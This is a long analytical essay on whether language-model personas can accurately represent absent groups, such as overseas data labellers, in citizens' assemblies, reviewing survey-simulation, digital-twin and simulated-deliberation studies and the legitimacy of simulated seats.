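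The proposal to simulate stakeholders is more convincing for judging a chatbot's replies than for filling a labeller's seat in an assembly. Nobody will convene 100 people to judge one answer about abortion, so the realistic alternative to a simulation is a rule written by a company's employees. An assembly on AI at work might make one decision that affects thousands of labellers for years, and its organisers can telephone some of them instead of simulating them.

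## Whether a persona says what its group would say

Organisers who use a persona instead of telephoning labellers rely on it to say roughly what labellers would say. Researchers have mostly tested this by asking people and personas the same survey questions and comparing the answers, a method they call silicon sampling. The personas may match a group's average answer, the spread of views within the group, its differences from other groups, or one particular person's answers, and they can match one of these without matching another.

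### Four standards of accuracy

Suppose five labellers use a scale from 1 (strongly against) to 5 (strongly in favour) to rate a proposal that firms should pay them by the hour. Two sets of personas then rate the same proposal in their place.

| | Ana | Bela | Chidi | Dina | Emeka | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The labellers | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| First set of personas | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
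| Second set of personas | 5 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Both sets match the average, but the first shows none of the disagreement. An assembly given only the first set would think labellers didn't much care how firms paid them, when four of the five feel strongly. The second set reproduces the spread of views exactly but gets the views of those four people completely wrong.

Now suppose employers give the proposal an average of 2, one point below the labellers. If the employer personas average 1 instead, the gap between the groups will look twice as large as it is, and the assembly might give up on a compromise it could have reached.

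How much each standard matters depends on the persona's purpose. For an assembly that wants to know what it has overlooked, the spread of opinion matters most, because the missing view may belong to a minority of labellers. A persona that claims to speak for Ana has to represent her own views accurately.

Argyle and colleagues introduced silicon sampling in 2023. They gave GPT-3, an early language model, descriptions of real people from a long-running survey of American voters. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (Wang, 2026) reports that the correlations among the simulated answers to a set of political questions mirrored those among the human answers. But Argyle and colleagues looked only at patterns across the whole sample. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) quotes them as saying that they "do not evaluate correspondence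 at the individual level".

In the same year, Santurkar and colleagues studied whose opinions the models reflect. They used 1,498 questions from Pew surveys and measured how far the models' answers would have to shift to match people's (described in Kumagae and Kaneko, 2026, *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*). Models that companies had tuned with human feedback gave answers closest to those of wealthier, more educated and more liberal Americans.

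### Default values and national averages

The Economist took a similar approach on a world scale, putting questions from the World Values Survey to 25 models. It placed the models on two axes, one from traditional to secular values and the other from an emphasis on security to an emphasis on personal freedom. Why Evolution Is True's *More biases of AI models* (2026) reports that most of the models had the secular and individualist lean that worried Landemore, even compared with Western democracies. The company that made a model was a poor predictor of its values. Tunguz (2026) notes that two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were far apart, while one of them was in almost the same position as OpenAI's GPT-4o.

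The Economist tested the models' default answers, without personas. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) found that telling a model to answer as an average person from a given country moved it only part of the way from its defaults towards that country's answers. They then tried describing people's values instead. To simulate Moldova, for example, they took real Moldovans' answers to some of the World Values Survey's questions and turned each answer into a description of what that person valued. The model answered other questions in character, and the researchers averaged the results.

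They tested this in ten countries with 12 models. The method usually predicted national averages better than naming the country or listing demographic traits did, and it helped most in countries such as Ghana that appear little in training text. The simulated answers still varied much less than people's until the researchers used survey data to widen the spread. They don't claim to predict individuals. The method needs a survey of the population, so it can extend a survey to new questions but can't replace one.

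Without such data, most of a persona's accuracy may come from the country it names. Wang compared two small language models with the European Social Survey, using 42 questions in 30 countries. When the personas included only age and gender, the typical correlation between simulated and real national averages was −0.03, no better than chance. Adding the country raised it to 0.52, but adding details such as income and politics brought no consistent improvement. An average of the neighbouring countries' survey results came closer to the real figures than any of the personas did.

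Larger models seem to do somewhat better on differences between groups. Imam (2026), in *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations*, examined 382 cases in which a group, such as an age band, clearly differed from its country's average. Every model was given the national result for each question and only had to predict how the group departed from it. Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 got the direction of the difference right about 79–83% of the time, compared with 77% for a simple statistical model that assumed each group would depart from the average as it usually had before. Imam, who sells a simulation product, reported 84% for his own model.

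### Groups as outsiders see them

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, tested whether a persona sounds like a member of a group or like an outsider's idea of one. They recruited 3,200 people in the United States and studied 16 identities, including Black women, members of Generation Z and people with impaired vision. People with each identity answered open questions as themselves, and other people answered while imitating them. Four models from 2023 also answered as people with each identity. The researchers used six measures of wording and content to assess whether each model's answers were closer to those of the group's members or those of the imitators.

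One question asked what it was like to have that identity in American society. Four models and six measures gave 24 comparisons for each identity. Personas with impaired vision were significantly closer to the imitators in 18 comparisons, non-binary personas in 16, and White personas in 23, so this doesn't happen only to disadvantaged groups. Most of the other identities showed no consistent pattern on that question.

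When a model gave its views on immigration as a person with impaired vision, it began, "While I may not be able to visually observe the nuances" of the border. A sighted person might well expect blindness to shape someone's opinion of border policy, even though a blind person may be thinking about wages.

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson trace this to the training text, which rarely records who wrote it. The words "non-binary person" may come from a journalist or an opponent, and non-binary people write a great deal without mentioning their identity, so a prompt that names the group draws on text *about* the group. In most of the tests with Black personas, replacing the label with a name common among Black Americans brought the answers closer to what members of the group had written. The words "data labeller" probably appear mostly in articles by journalists and researchers and in advertisements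 by firms that sell the labellers' work.

Within each group, the models' answers also varied less than people's on nearly every measure. When the researchers sorted the answers into five categories, 100 answers from GPT-4 typically covered only three. Training rewards a model for producing the most likely text, so it rarely answers as an unusual member of a group would. The researchers tried raising the temperature, a setting that makes the output more random, but GPT-4 started writing nonsense before its opinions became as varied as people's.

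These models are now old, but newer ones have the same problem. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) gave three current models the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of real American respondents. In every test, the personas followed their party more closely than people do. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol was the most extreme. Within each party, its answers had only 41% of the human spread, and party explained 7.6 times as much of the variation as it did among people. Its answers on unrelated subjects, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 4.6 times as strongly correlated as people's. Unlike the other two models, GPT-6.1-Sol answered all of a persona's questions at once, which may have made its answers more consistent.

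Telling a model that real people hold mixed views, or adding a life story, reduced these correlations but made each persona answer more randomly. On one model, personas with such additions were only 33–59% as consistent as people who answered the same questions again ten days later. An assembly could easily mistake this randomness for diversity, for example by treating one simulated labeller's contradictory answers about hourly pay as the views of two kinds of labeller.

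Bang and colleagues did better by giving each persona fixed opinions that departed from its party's line on particular issues. They drew the departures from a general formula and then adjusted the results to match published survey figures for each party, but nobody publishes such figures for data labellers.

Personas may match a group's average answer to every question and still combine answers in ways that no real person does. Suppose half of all labellers want both hourly pay and fixed shifts, and the other half want neither. Personas could match the 50% support for each while half of them wanted only one. Kumagae and Kaneko looked for this problem by comparing complete sets of 100 answers. For the World Values Survey respondents who were hardest to match, the distance to the most similar persona was 20–28% greater than the distance to the most similar other person, across the six models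 in the main test. This matters in an assembly because members would question a persona as if it were one person with a coherent set of views.

### Interviews and digital twins

A model can also work from a detailed record of one person. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) describes two-hour interviews that an AI conducted with 1,052 American adults. The participants also took the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and took it again two weeks later. The latest version of the work uses Claude Opus 5.5 to predict their answers.

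| Basis of the prediction | Answers that matched |
|---|---|
| The commonest answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Demographic traits | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

A persona with only demographic traits did barely better than giving everyone the most common answer. Using the interview and survey together closed about two thirds of the gap between that persona and people's own consistency, and raised the spread of answers from 70% to 87% of the human spread. A randomly chosen fifth of each interview gave 67.1% accuracy, which suggests that even a half-hour conversation with a labeller would help a lot. But none of the extra information helped to predict what people did in games with real money.

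Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) reached a less favourable conclusion in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. A digital twin is a model that simulates a particular person from extensive information about them, in this case their answers to more than 500 questions. The researchers ran 19 new studies with the same people and their twins, and compared the two on 164 outcomes. The average correlation between person and twin was 0.20, which they liken to the correlation between height and intelligence. On a measure of how close simulated answers were to the people's own, the twins scored 74.8%, personas with only demographic traits scored 74.6%, and random answers scored 62.9%.

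The twins' answers were also closer to what the same model said when given no personal information than to what the people they represented said. Their answers varied too little on 154 of the 164 outcomes and were less accurate for people with less education or lower incomes. The twins were more accepting of hiring by algorithm than their human counterparts and found targeted advertising less intrusive. In an assembly on AI at work, errors like these would favour the employers who want to use the technology.

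The two projects' results may differ partly because of the questions they used. Park and colleagues tested their simulations on a famous survey, whereas many of Peng and colleagues' studies were new. People tend to stick with a preselected option, and the twins reproduced this effect in a classic experiment but not in a new one, possibly because they were drawing on published accounts of the classic result. An assembly's questions are usually new, so Peng and colleagues' project is probably the better guide to how a persona would perform there.

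The models differed too. Peng and colleagues mainly used GPT-4.1, which is much older than Opus 5.5, although switching to GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro did not improve their results overall. Park and colleagues repeated one of their tests and found that a simulation given a person's interview and survey answers agreed with that person 73% of the time and with a generic simulation 64% of the time. Detailed interviews clearly help, but how much they help on unfamiliar questions is uncertain.

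Digital twins can match an average effect without being useful for predicting individuals' answers. In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement*, Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) compared people with their twins in 12 experiments. In one, the wording of a choice shifted people's answers by 0.76 standard deviations and the twins' by 0.94, which is fairly close. But among people who saw the same wording, the correlation between their answers and their twins' was 0.003.

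This limits how much a simulation can add to a survey. If the correlation between people and their twins is *r*, even an unlimited number of extra twins can reduce the variance of an estimated average by at most *r*². With Peng and colleagues' correlation of 0.20, the maximum reduction is 4%, so a survey of 1,000 people with unlimited twins would be about as precise as a survey of 1,042 people without them.

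When the twins were used without any survey, their average answer was typically about a third of a standard deviation from the human average. Peng and colleagues calculate that asking ten people would give an error of roughly that size. Organisers who can telephone ten randomly chosen labellers may therefore learn as much about the average labeller as they would from a large set of personas, and they can also ask the ten what they meant.

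### Checking personas of people nobody has asked

Every result so far comes from comparing simulated answers with real ones. But if organisers already had labellers' answers to the assembly's questions, they would have little need for personas. Simulation is most attractive for groups that nobody has asked, and its accuracy for those groups is unknown.

Organisers might try to measure the error in one group and correct for it in another. Suppose personas of Kenyan labellers predict that 70% want hourly pay, and a survey in Kenya finds that 50% do. There is no survey in the Philippines, where the personas predict 65%. The organisers could add the error they found in Kenya:

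corrected estimate = 65 + (50 − 70) = 45%.

This correction is right only if the model makes the same error in both countries. Wang, Hunt and colleagues tried a similar one and stress that it can't establish accuracy in the second population without human answers from that population.

The errors probably do differ, and tests on well-documented groups are likely to make personas look more accurate than they would be for an absent one. The twins were worse for poorer and less educated people, and ordinary personas were worse for Ghana than for the United Kingdom. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson add that 37% of the world's population had never used the internet, so little of the training text can have come from them. Park and colleagues shrank the gap in accuracy between education levels from 6.9 points to 2.7, but they did it by interviewing and surveying the people concerned.

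How much organisers can check also depends on why a group is absent. People who decline an invitation may still fill in a questionnaire. For example, the organisers of the Swiss assembly on AI could have tested personas of non-volunteers against the answers of the 557 people who completed their survey but didn't volunteer. They had no answers from the more than 6,000 people who never replied.

A national survey may reach only a handful of people from a very small group, such as people who are both deaf and blind. If ten of them answer a yes-or-no question and the group is evenly divided, the margin of error is about 31 percentage points, which is too wide to tell a good persona from a poor one. Organisers would need to survey the group separately, perhaps with help from an organisation its members trust.

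Labellers abroad and undocumented residents can answer questions if somebody finds them, although undocumented residents may not answer frankly if they fear the authorities. Checking a persona against either group takes much of the same work as consulting the group directly. The check could still be worthwhile if the assembly wants the persona to give quick replies to follow-up questions while the labellers are asleep or at work. Those replies would be unchecked until somebody asked the labellers the same questions.

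The closest researchers could come to testing a persona for people not yet born would be a test on the past. Talkie, a model The Economist examined, learned only from text written before 1931. Researchers could have it speak for people in 1981, when the World Values Survey began, and compare its answers with the survey's. A match would be some evidence that a model can anticipate how values change, though values may change differently over the next 50 years. Animals have no opinions about policy for a persona to match. Organisers could compare a simulated pig's demands with what scientists know about pigs' needs, but a vet could tell the assembly about those needs directly.

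### The errors of human advocates

Defenders of simulation can reply that people also misjudge one another. Wang, Hunt and colleagues discuss a 2020 survey by Moore-Berg and colleagues of 1,056 American Democrats and Republicans. Supporters of the two parties were about equally prejudiced against each other, but each side thought the other was roughly twice as prejudiced as the other side reported being. National stereotypes can also be wrong even when most people share them. Whether accuracy would entitle anyone to speak for a group is a separate question.

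People who know a group well can also misrepresent it. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson describe how relatives and carers speaking for autistic people have often called for medical treatment, while many autistic people would have preferred inclusion and less stigma. If no labeller is coming, a persona can be useful without being as good as one, but it has to be better than whoever would otherwise speak for labellers, such as a charity worker, or than the members' own guesses.

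Existing studies don't show whether a persona or an outsider comes closer to what a group's members say. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson found that personas often sounded more like outsiders than like members, but they measured how close the models were to each set of people, not how close outsiders were to members.

Researchers could compare how well personas, human advocates and ordinary assembly members predict a group's answers. They would choose several groups they can survey, including some that people have rarely written about, and draft new questions so that the models can't rely on published results. They would collect all the predictions before the survey, including those from a simple rule, such as assuming that the group will answer like the rest of the country. They could then survey a random sample of each group and score every prediction on how closely it matched the group's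 average answer, the spread of its answers and its difference from other groups. Where the personas and advocates had the same information about particular people, the researchers could score predictions about those individuals too.

Members of the group could also read statements by personas and advocates without knowing which was which, and choose those they would want an assembly to hear. If they chose the personas' statements more often, even in groups with little written about them, organisers would have some reason to trust personas for a group they can't reach. If this happened only in well-documented groups, organisers would have very little evidence that personas could stand in for overseas labellers.

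## Whether personas deliberate as people do

A persona could match labellers' survey answers and still be a poor substitute for them in an assembly, because members also have to respond to each other. If employers offer an hourly wage in exchange for extra error checks, a labeller might accept, refuse or ask for something else. A persona will also reply, but its reply may have little to do with the offer. Two projects published in 2026 had language models deliberate with each other and compared the results with those of real citizens.

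### A measure of shared reasoning

Opinion change is a poor sign of good deliberation, because people also change their minds to fit in. *How Deliberation Happens* (Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues, 2023) instead uses the Deliberative Reason Index (DRI), which compares how far members agree on reasons with how far they agree on policies. A group can score well without reaching a consensus, as long as members who disagree about the policy disagree to a similar degree about the reasons for it.

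One of their cases is a citizens' jury in Queensland, Australia, about a rough track through the Daintree rainforest. Jurors sorted statements, such as a claim that erosion from the track was damaging coral reefs, by how much they agreed with them. They also ranked five policies, ranging from sealing the track to closing it. For any two jurors, the researchers can then calculate one correlation between how they sorted the statements and another between how they ranked the policies. The gap between the two correlations measures how inconsistent the pair is.

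*The Deliberative Deficit*, by Maurice Flechtner, gives this formula for a whole group:

DRI = 1 − (2/*m*) · Σ |*r* − *p*|,

where *r* is a pair's correlation on reasons, *p* is its correlation on policies, and the sum covers all *m* pairs. Suppose three labellers discuss a rule on error checks.

| Pair | Agreement on reasons | Agreement on policies | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Bela | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
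| Ana and Chidi | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Bela and Chidi | −0.2 | −0.5 | 0.3 |

The gaps add up to 0.9, so the group's DRI is 1 − (2/3)(0.9) = 0.4. Bela and Chidi disagree about nearly everything, yet they are more consistent than Ana and Chidi, who share many reasons but draw different conclusions.

Flechtner gives the index a range from −1 to 1, but the formula can produce lower scores. Two people who agree completely on reasons but rank the policies in opposite orders have a gap of 2, which makes their DRI 1 − 2 × 2 = −3. This hardly matters in practice, since Niemeyer and colleagues report that most groups score between 0 and 1, with random answers producing a score near 0. More importantly, scores from different studies may not be comparable. Kreia Umbelino and Veri's (2026) software package for calculating the index, *deliberr*, offers both an "original" and an "adjusted" formula. Even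 with the same formula, scores are strictly comparable only between groups that answered the same survey. Looking at how much a group's score changes is safer.

The Queensland jury's score rose from −0.07 to 0.49. Niemeyer and colleagues found an increase in 16 of 19 forums, all in Western countries, and taking part raised the index by 0.11 on average. In a Swedish study, a control group that only filled in the survey did not improve. Reading balanced information can also raise the index, so discussion may not explain the whole increase. The gains were largest where organisers had first spent time building trust, for example by having members write their own rules for the discussion.

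The index has a weakness that matters much more for language models than for people. Five identical copies of a model would agree perfectly on reasons and policies, and so would score 1 without having reasoned about anything. Any study that uses the index on language models therefore also needs to measure how much the members' views differed at the start.

### Five agents and twelve assembly topics

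Flechtner's benchmark includes such a measure. Its 1,980 runs each had five AI agents and covered 12 topics from real citizens' assemblies. The runs used 11 configurations of models from late 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, and two configurations mixed models from different companies. The agents answered the DRI survey, discussed the topic for two rounds and answered the survey again. A third of the runs skipped the discussion, to show how much the answers would change without it. The table compares the agents with people. The agents' DRI figure comes from the runs with the longer of the two prompts.

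| Measure | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of discussion (0 to 4) | 2.98 | 2.94 |
| Change in DRI | +0.10 | +0.03 |
| Average distance between members' views at the start | 18.8 | 6.5 |
| Change in that distance | −1.2 | +0.3 to +0.4 |

The scores in the first row come from software that rates contributions for qualities such as justification and respect. The people scored took part in a Europe-wide deliberative poll. The agents scored about as well as the people, and more uniformly. But discussion did little to align the agents' reasons and policies. When they had only a basic instruction to deliberate, the gain was even smaller and may have been zero.

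The agents did best on a practical local question about an old bridge in Fremantle, Australia, where the index rose by about 0.24. It fell on Swiss health-care reform and a begging policy in Uppsala, Sweden. Flechtner infers that models struggle most where people's values conflict, which is where an assembly is most useful. This is plausible, but 12 topics are too few to establish it.

The comparison of DRI gains is also less decisive than it looks. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.20 for people and from just below zero to 0.08 for the models, so the two overlap. People also had far more material to work with than the agents, which had only ten contributions from five speakers. The agents also had less room to improve if their reasons and policies were already fairly consistent at the start.

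The agents' lack of diversity is much clearer. They started with about a third as much variety as people, and even groups that mixed models from different companies had only about half as much. People's views moved closer together as they talked, while the agents' views stayed about as close as before or moved slightly apart. Flechtner found that agents in the transcripts acknowledged one another and elaborated on a position they already shared, but rarely defended incompatible views, so five such agents could discuss labellers' pay thoughtfully without any of them refusing anything.

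Discussion between models can help when a question has a right answer. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026), three small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google made better judgements after discussing tasks that included estimating a physical quantity, forecasting events and detecting hidden malicious behaviour by a stronger AI agent. This worked only when the models came from different families, so diversity seems to matter there too. But while models can correct each other's estimates, no measurement will settle whether labellers should accept more checking in return for better pay.

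In a separate study, which Flechtner summarises, Gustavo Kreia Umbelino and Francesco Veri compared 54 models with 526 people who had taken part in 24 deliberations. They gave each model the same survey as the people and calculated how well its answers fitted the group's pattern of reasons and policies. On this measure, the models averaged 0.18 and the people 0.34. People did better in 19 of the 24 deliberations, although 31 of the models performed about as well as people on average. Newer and larger models had no clear advantage.

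This test is hard for the models because the people had just worked out a shared understanding with their group, while the models had no personas and had not seen the discussion. A person who joined on the last day might also have fitted in badly. Comparing the models with such newcomers would show how much of the gap comes from missing the discussion.

### Personas from real assembly members

All five agents in the main benchmark had the same instructions, which might explain why they sounded alike. Flechtner therefore ran a pilot of 60 deliberations with personas, using two models and three of the topics. An algorithm sorted the members of each real assembly into five clusters by their reasons before deliberation. A language model wrote a profile of each cluster's outlook, and another model checked that the profile conveyed that outlook. Each simulated group had one persona from each cluster.

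The personas disagreed more than people did at the start. The distance between their views was 27.7, compared with 18.8 for people and 7.5 without personas. This was probably too much disagreement, because each profile concentrated on the five statements that most distinguished its cluster from everyone else. The clusters also varied greatly in size. In an Australian deliberation on energy, a persona based on one person had as much say as a persona based on 14.

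The extra diversity did not improve the index. The estimated effect was −0.06, which could easily be chance. The personas' agreement on reasons rose by 0.07, but their agreement on policies did not change. Among people, agreement on reasons rose by 0.08 and agreement on policies by 0.10.

People's agreement on reasons rose slightly more than the personas' did, and the two groups differed mainly in that the personas' policy rankings didn't change. These figures don't show what Flechtner concludes, that language models tend to adjust their reasons to suit their policies while people do the opposite. The prompts may have kept the personas' rankings fixed. Each profile described the policies its persona would support, and the model was also instructed to "adopt this viewpoint consistently" in both the survey and the discussion. People given the same instructions might not have changed their rankings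 either.

The pilot shows that giving agents different opinions isn't enough to make them deliberate like an assembly. To find out whether they could do so with other instructions, researchers would need more runs in which the personas were free to change their minds. They could use DelibSim, the software behind the benchmark, which *Can LLMs deliberate?* describes and makes available.

### Korean personas and the Korean public

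Flechtner's personas were based on people who had filled in the survey, but organisers will often have to use invented citizens. Jang and colleagues tested 640 invented personas, balanced by age, sex, education and region of South Korea, each with a life story. They first compared the personas' opinions with the public's, using eight questions from two national surveys, one about the environment and one about the country's low birth rate. Each persona had to choose between two positions.

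With OpenAI's GPT-6-sol, the personas' answers were off by 29 percentage points on average within each demographic group. For example, practically all the personas preferred flexible work for parents to higher parental-leave benefits, compared with 61% of the public. In 110 comparisons of which of two groups favoured a position more, the personas got the direction right in 49 and reversed it in 51, and ten were ties.

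Guessing that the Korean public was evenly divided on every question would have given an average error of about 9 points on the overall results, compared with 31 for the personas. The personas were wrong mainly because they were far too unanimous.

More detailed descriptions did not solve the problem. Without any persona, the model's error was 41 points. Adding age, sex, education and region reduced it to 30, but adding a life story did not reduce it further, with the error at 31. The other five models were off by 23 to 31 points, and a set of American personas was off by 33. The errors were about as large when the personas received the surveys' original questions and options, so the two-way choice did not cause them.

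The personas' answers to those original questions were also more alike than real people's. On three questions about the environment, two personas of the same age group, sex, education and region picked the same two options almost half the time, compared with 4% to 8% of the time for two real people with the same traits.

### Debates with nobody listening

Jang and colleagues then put the personas in groups of six, with three on each side, for three rounds of debate. They asked each persona privately which side it was on, before the debate and after every round. Between 35% and 50% of the personas changed sides, and on six of the seven questions the even split became a clear majority. A reader of the transcripts would probably have thought one side had the better arguments.

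But much the same thing happened in what the researchers call a sealed monologue, in which each persona spoke three times and saw only its own earlier contributions. After both the debates and the monologues, an average of 5.7 of the six personas favoured putting the environment before economic growth. In five of the six models, the average outcome across all the questions differed between the two formats by less than half a persona per group.

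Other speakers did have a small effect. With GPT-6-sol, the outcome of a debate differed from that of the matching monologue by about 0.3 personas more than two runs of the same monologue differed from each other. Most of this effect came from the question of whether to protect the environment through stronger penalties or voluntary efforts, the only one on which the personas were seriously divided at the start. Discussion may therefore matter more where a model doesn't already lean heavily to one side.

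Amir Taubenfeld and colleagues found in 2024 that models playing opposing partisans drifted towards their default views, whichever party they were playing. Something similar seems to have happened in the Korean debates. On six of the seven questions, groups reached nearly the same outcome whether they had started all in favour, all against or evenly split. Sometimes a majority came to support a position that no member had held at the start.

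The debaters sometimes drifted to a position other than the one the model gives without a persona. Without a persona, GPT-6-sol almost always favoured spending limited climate funds on renewable energy before protection against floods and heat waves. But 97% of the Korean personas favoured protection first, and nearly all the debaters did by the end. They seem to drift towards the answer the model gives for most personas of that kind. A simulated labeller might similarly drift towards the answers the model gives for a typical labeller, even if its profile describes an unusual one.

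The drift mostly stopped when the first-round prompt included an added line saying which side the persona supported. The share of personas that changed sides fell from about half to almost none in GPT-6-sol, and to 27% or less in the other models. Much of this effect depended on the persona's own words. When the researchers left them out of the transcript before asking for its opinion, many more personas changed sides.

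This is a serious problem for anyone who wants a persona to negotiate. If the organisers write in the prompt that the labeller supports hourly pay, the persona will probably keep to that position whatever the arguments, but if they leave this out, it may well give way even when nobody makes an argument. The assembly's members could take either response as evidence of what labellers would accept, when the organisers had largely determined it by adding or omitting one sentence.

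Members would have trouble noticing this from the conversation. Two other language models scored the debates, and groups in which no persona moved did at least as well on justification, respect and responding to others as groups in which about half did. These scores are rough, since two of the researchers agreed only weakly on everything except respect when they rated a sample of the contributions themselves. GPT-6-sol also scored its own debates higher than the other two models did, at 2.75 out of 3 for justification against 1.95.

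### The reactor poll with simulated members

Jang and colleagues compared simulated deliberation with a real event, the South Korean reactor poll of 2017. They built 498 agents from the records of respondents to the first survey, choosing records that matched the actual panel on initial opinion, age and sex. Each agent's profile included the person's age, sex, province, occupation and party, but not their opinion of the reactors. The agents read a short summary of each side's case and debated in groups of six.

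The table shows the percentage in favour of resuming construction, among those who chose a side. The last column shows the result for each group when the same agents gave monologues without hearing one another.

| | At the start | After reading | After discussion | After monologues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57 | 59 | 59 | |
| GPT-6-sol | 47 | 41 | 44 | 46 |
| GPT-6-luna | 70 | 63 | 45 | 48 |
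| GPT-4.1-mini | 43 | 39 | 49 | 48 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 29 | 34 | 31 | 28 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 51 | 35 | 37 | 46 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 89 | 61 | 43 | 49 |

All six models ended with a majority for halting construction, the opposite of the panel's decision. Their starting results differed by as much as 60 points, although every model had profiles of the same people.

The real panel's figure held steady at 59%, even though about 36% of its members were undecided at the start and only 3% at the end. Counting everyone, support for resuming rose from about 37% to 57%, and support for halting from 28% to 39%. The process helped a third of the panel make up their minds, and they divided in roughly the same proportions as the members who already had a view. The table for the agents can't show this kind of change, because the agents had to pick a side every time.

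The personas were better at comparing groups than they had been on the national surveys, perhaps because these profiles included a political party. Where real groups differed by more than five points, every model identified the more supportive group in at least 17 of 21 comparisons. But the models' estimates for each group were off by 10 to 32 points on average.

When Jang and colleagues asked directly, all six models correctly answered that the panel had recommended resuming construction, so a lack of information about the outcome doesn't explain their errors. Hiding the poll's identity by giving the plant a fictional name didn't help. No model came more than two points closer to the real result, and three moved further away.

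In another test, each agent read an argument against its own position, and the researchers varied only the argument's source label. GPT-6-sol's agents switched sides 93% of the time when the argument was labelled as their own, 75% when it had no label, 34% when it was labelled as an expert's and 18% when it was labelled as another participant's. In every model, an argument labelled as another participant's was less persuasive than the same argument without a label. Niemeyer and colleagues cite research finding that members of human groups persuade each other more effectively than anyone else does.

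Panel members in the real poll had three days of presentations, questions to experts and moderated discussion, while the simulated agents had only two summaries of about 340 Korean characters each and three turns of two to four sentences. The researchers wrote the summaries themselves, and different summaries might have changed the agents' answers differently. These limits can't explain the first survey, though, where five of the six models already differed clearly from the panel before the agents had read anything.

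Five facts also give a model little information about a person. Adding the respondent's original opinion brought the final results of five models to between 51% and 54% in favor of resuming construction, but mostly because the agents took the side they were given. Long interviews might help more, as they did when researchers used them to predict survey answers.

Jang and colleagues also switched off the models' reasoning mode, in which a model works through a problem before answering, and several of the models were small and cheap. Stronger models with reasoning switched on might respond better to each other. Flechtner's benchmark included models with reasoning, and they showed the same lack of diversity, but it had no monologue test. Its agents either discussed the issue or answered the survey twice with nothing in between. The monologue test needs no human participants, so it would be worth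 repeating on every new generation of models.

### Using a simulated debate to find arguments

The organisers of the assembly on AI at work have in mind a single persona deliberating with a group of people, which neither project tried. People would bring the disagreement that the simulated groups lacked, but the test with labelled arguments suggests that the persona might give their points too little weight.

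A persona can raise a point that nobody else has thought of, even if it doesn't change its mind for good reasons. Flechtner accepts that models can prompt people to consider what they have missed, as long as people judge it for themselves. Yet he criticises the campus assembly in which Fulay and Roy used personas to raise missing perspectives, arguing that a model can't reason from someone else's point of view. This criticism seems too harsh, because the student delegates decided whether each concern mattered and rejected most of the questions the model wrote.

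The Korean debates are somewhat encouraging for this use. GPT-6-sol's personas gave an average of 2.3 distinct reasons in their first contribution and 4.1 by the end, and about three quarters gave reasons for both sides. But Jang and colleagues had surveys of people's opinions and no record of their arguments, so they couldn't check whether Koreans actually give these reasons or whether the personas had left out important ones. Flechtner measured how agents rated statements that researchers had already collected, which also doesn't show whether the agents would have thought of those statements.

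Researchers could test whether personas raise the same arguments as people by simulating an assembly that recorded its discussions. They would give the model the same question without showing it the recordings, then count how many of the members' arguments it produced. They could also ask the members whether any of the model's other arguments would have been worth discussing. A simulation that produced most common arguments but missed those of small minorities would be of little use to organisers worried about an absent group.

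Such a test should include the sealed monologues, which scored at least as well as the debates on justification. Organisers who only want a list of arguments may therefore not need the personas to talk to each other.

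## Whether a simulated stakeholder can take an absent group's place

Organisers who only want a list of arguments can print one, but Nicholas Croce has proposed going further and giving AI agents that represent marginalised groups, and perhaps animals and ecosystems, a place and a voice in democratic assemblies. The political theorist Lowry Pressly (2026) discusses this proposal in a draft of *Talk to a Human . . . Speak to a Human* and doubts that AI agents can be partners in democratic deliberation.

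Today's language-model personas would make poor assembly members. They are least reliable for the groups that people have written least about, and in debates they often change sides even when nobody has argued with them. Developers may fix both problems, but we would still need to know what authority an assembly could claim over people represented by a model.

### Two conclusions from one argument

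The argument for a simulated seat goes like this:

1. An assembly's legitimacy depends on which perspectives are present when it deliberates.
2. A language model can supply a missing perspective.
3. Without the model, nobody in the assembly would voice that perspective.
4. So a simulated seat is better than an empty one.
5. So an assembly with a simulated seat has the same standing towards the absent group as it would have if the group had a member.

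A simulated data labeller might improve a rule on error checks without giving the assembly any more authority over labellers. Similarly, if you are abroad and a friend bids at an auction for a painting she thinks you would like, she may be right, and you may be glad she bid, but you don't owe the auctioneer anything, because you never asked her to bid for you.

The table compares the persona with an empty seat and with a real labeller, whom the organisers draw by lot from a list of labellers abroad.

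| Source of legitimacy | Empty seat | Persona | Labeller drawn by lot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal chance of selection | None for labellers | None for labellers | Equal among labellers on the list |
| Likeness | None | Its statements may resemble labellers' | She does the work |
| Deliberation | Labellers' arguments may be missing | Some arguments, which no labeller has checked | Arguments, evidence and answers |
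| Authorisation | None | None | Her own agreement, but not other labellers' |
| Accountability | None | Organisers can change the prompt, but labellers can't | Other labellers can challenge her, but not remove her |

The persona helps mainly with deliberation. It might also represent a discourse about labelling, even if no labeller shares it. It adds nothing to equal chances, authorisation or accountability, because these depend on the labellers' own relationship to the assembly, not on which perspectives it hears, and hearing all of the labellers' arguments would not mean that any of them had agreed to anything.

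Defenders of personas can reply that a real labeller has little more authority to represent other labellers, since none of them chose her. The residents in the assembly have the same weakness. This is a good objection to the claim that one labeller could speak with authority for all of them, but it lowers the standing of an assembly with a labeller without raising that of an assembly with a persona. The labeller has also agreed to take part, will have to live with the result, and can tell the other members that she speaks only for herself.

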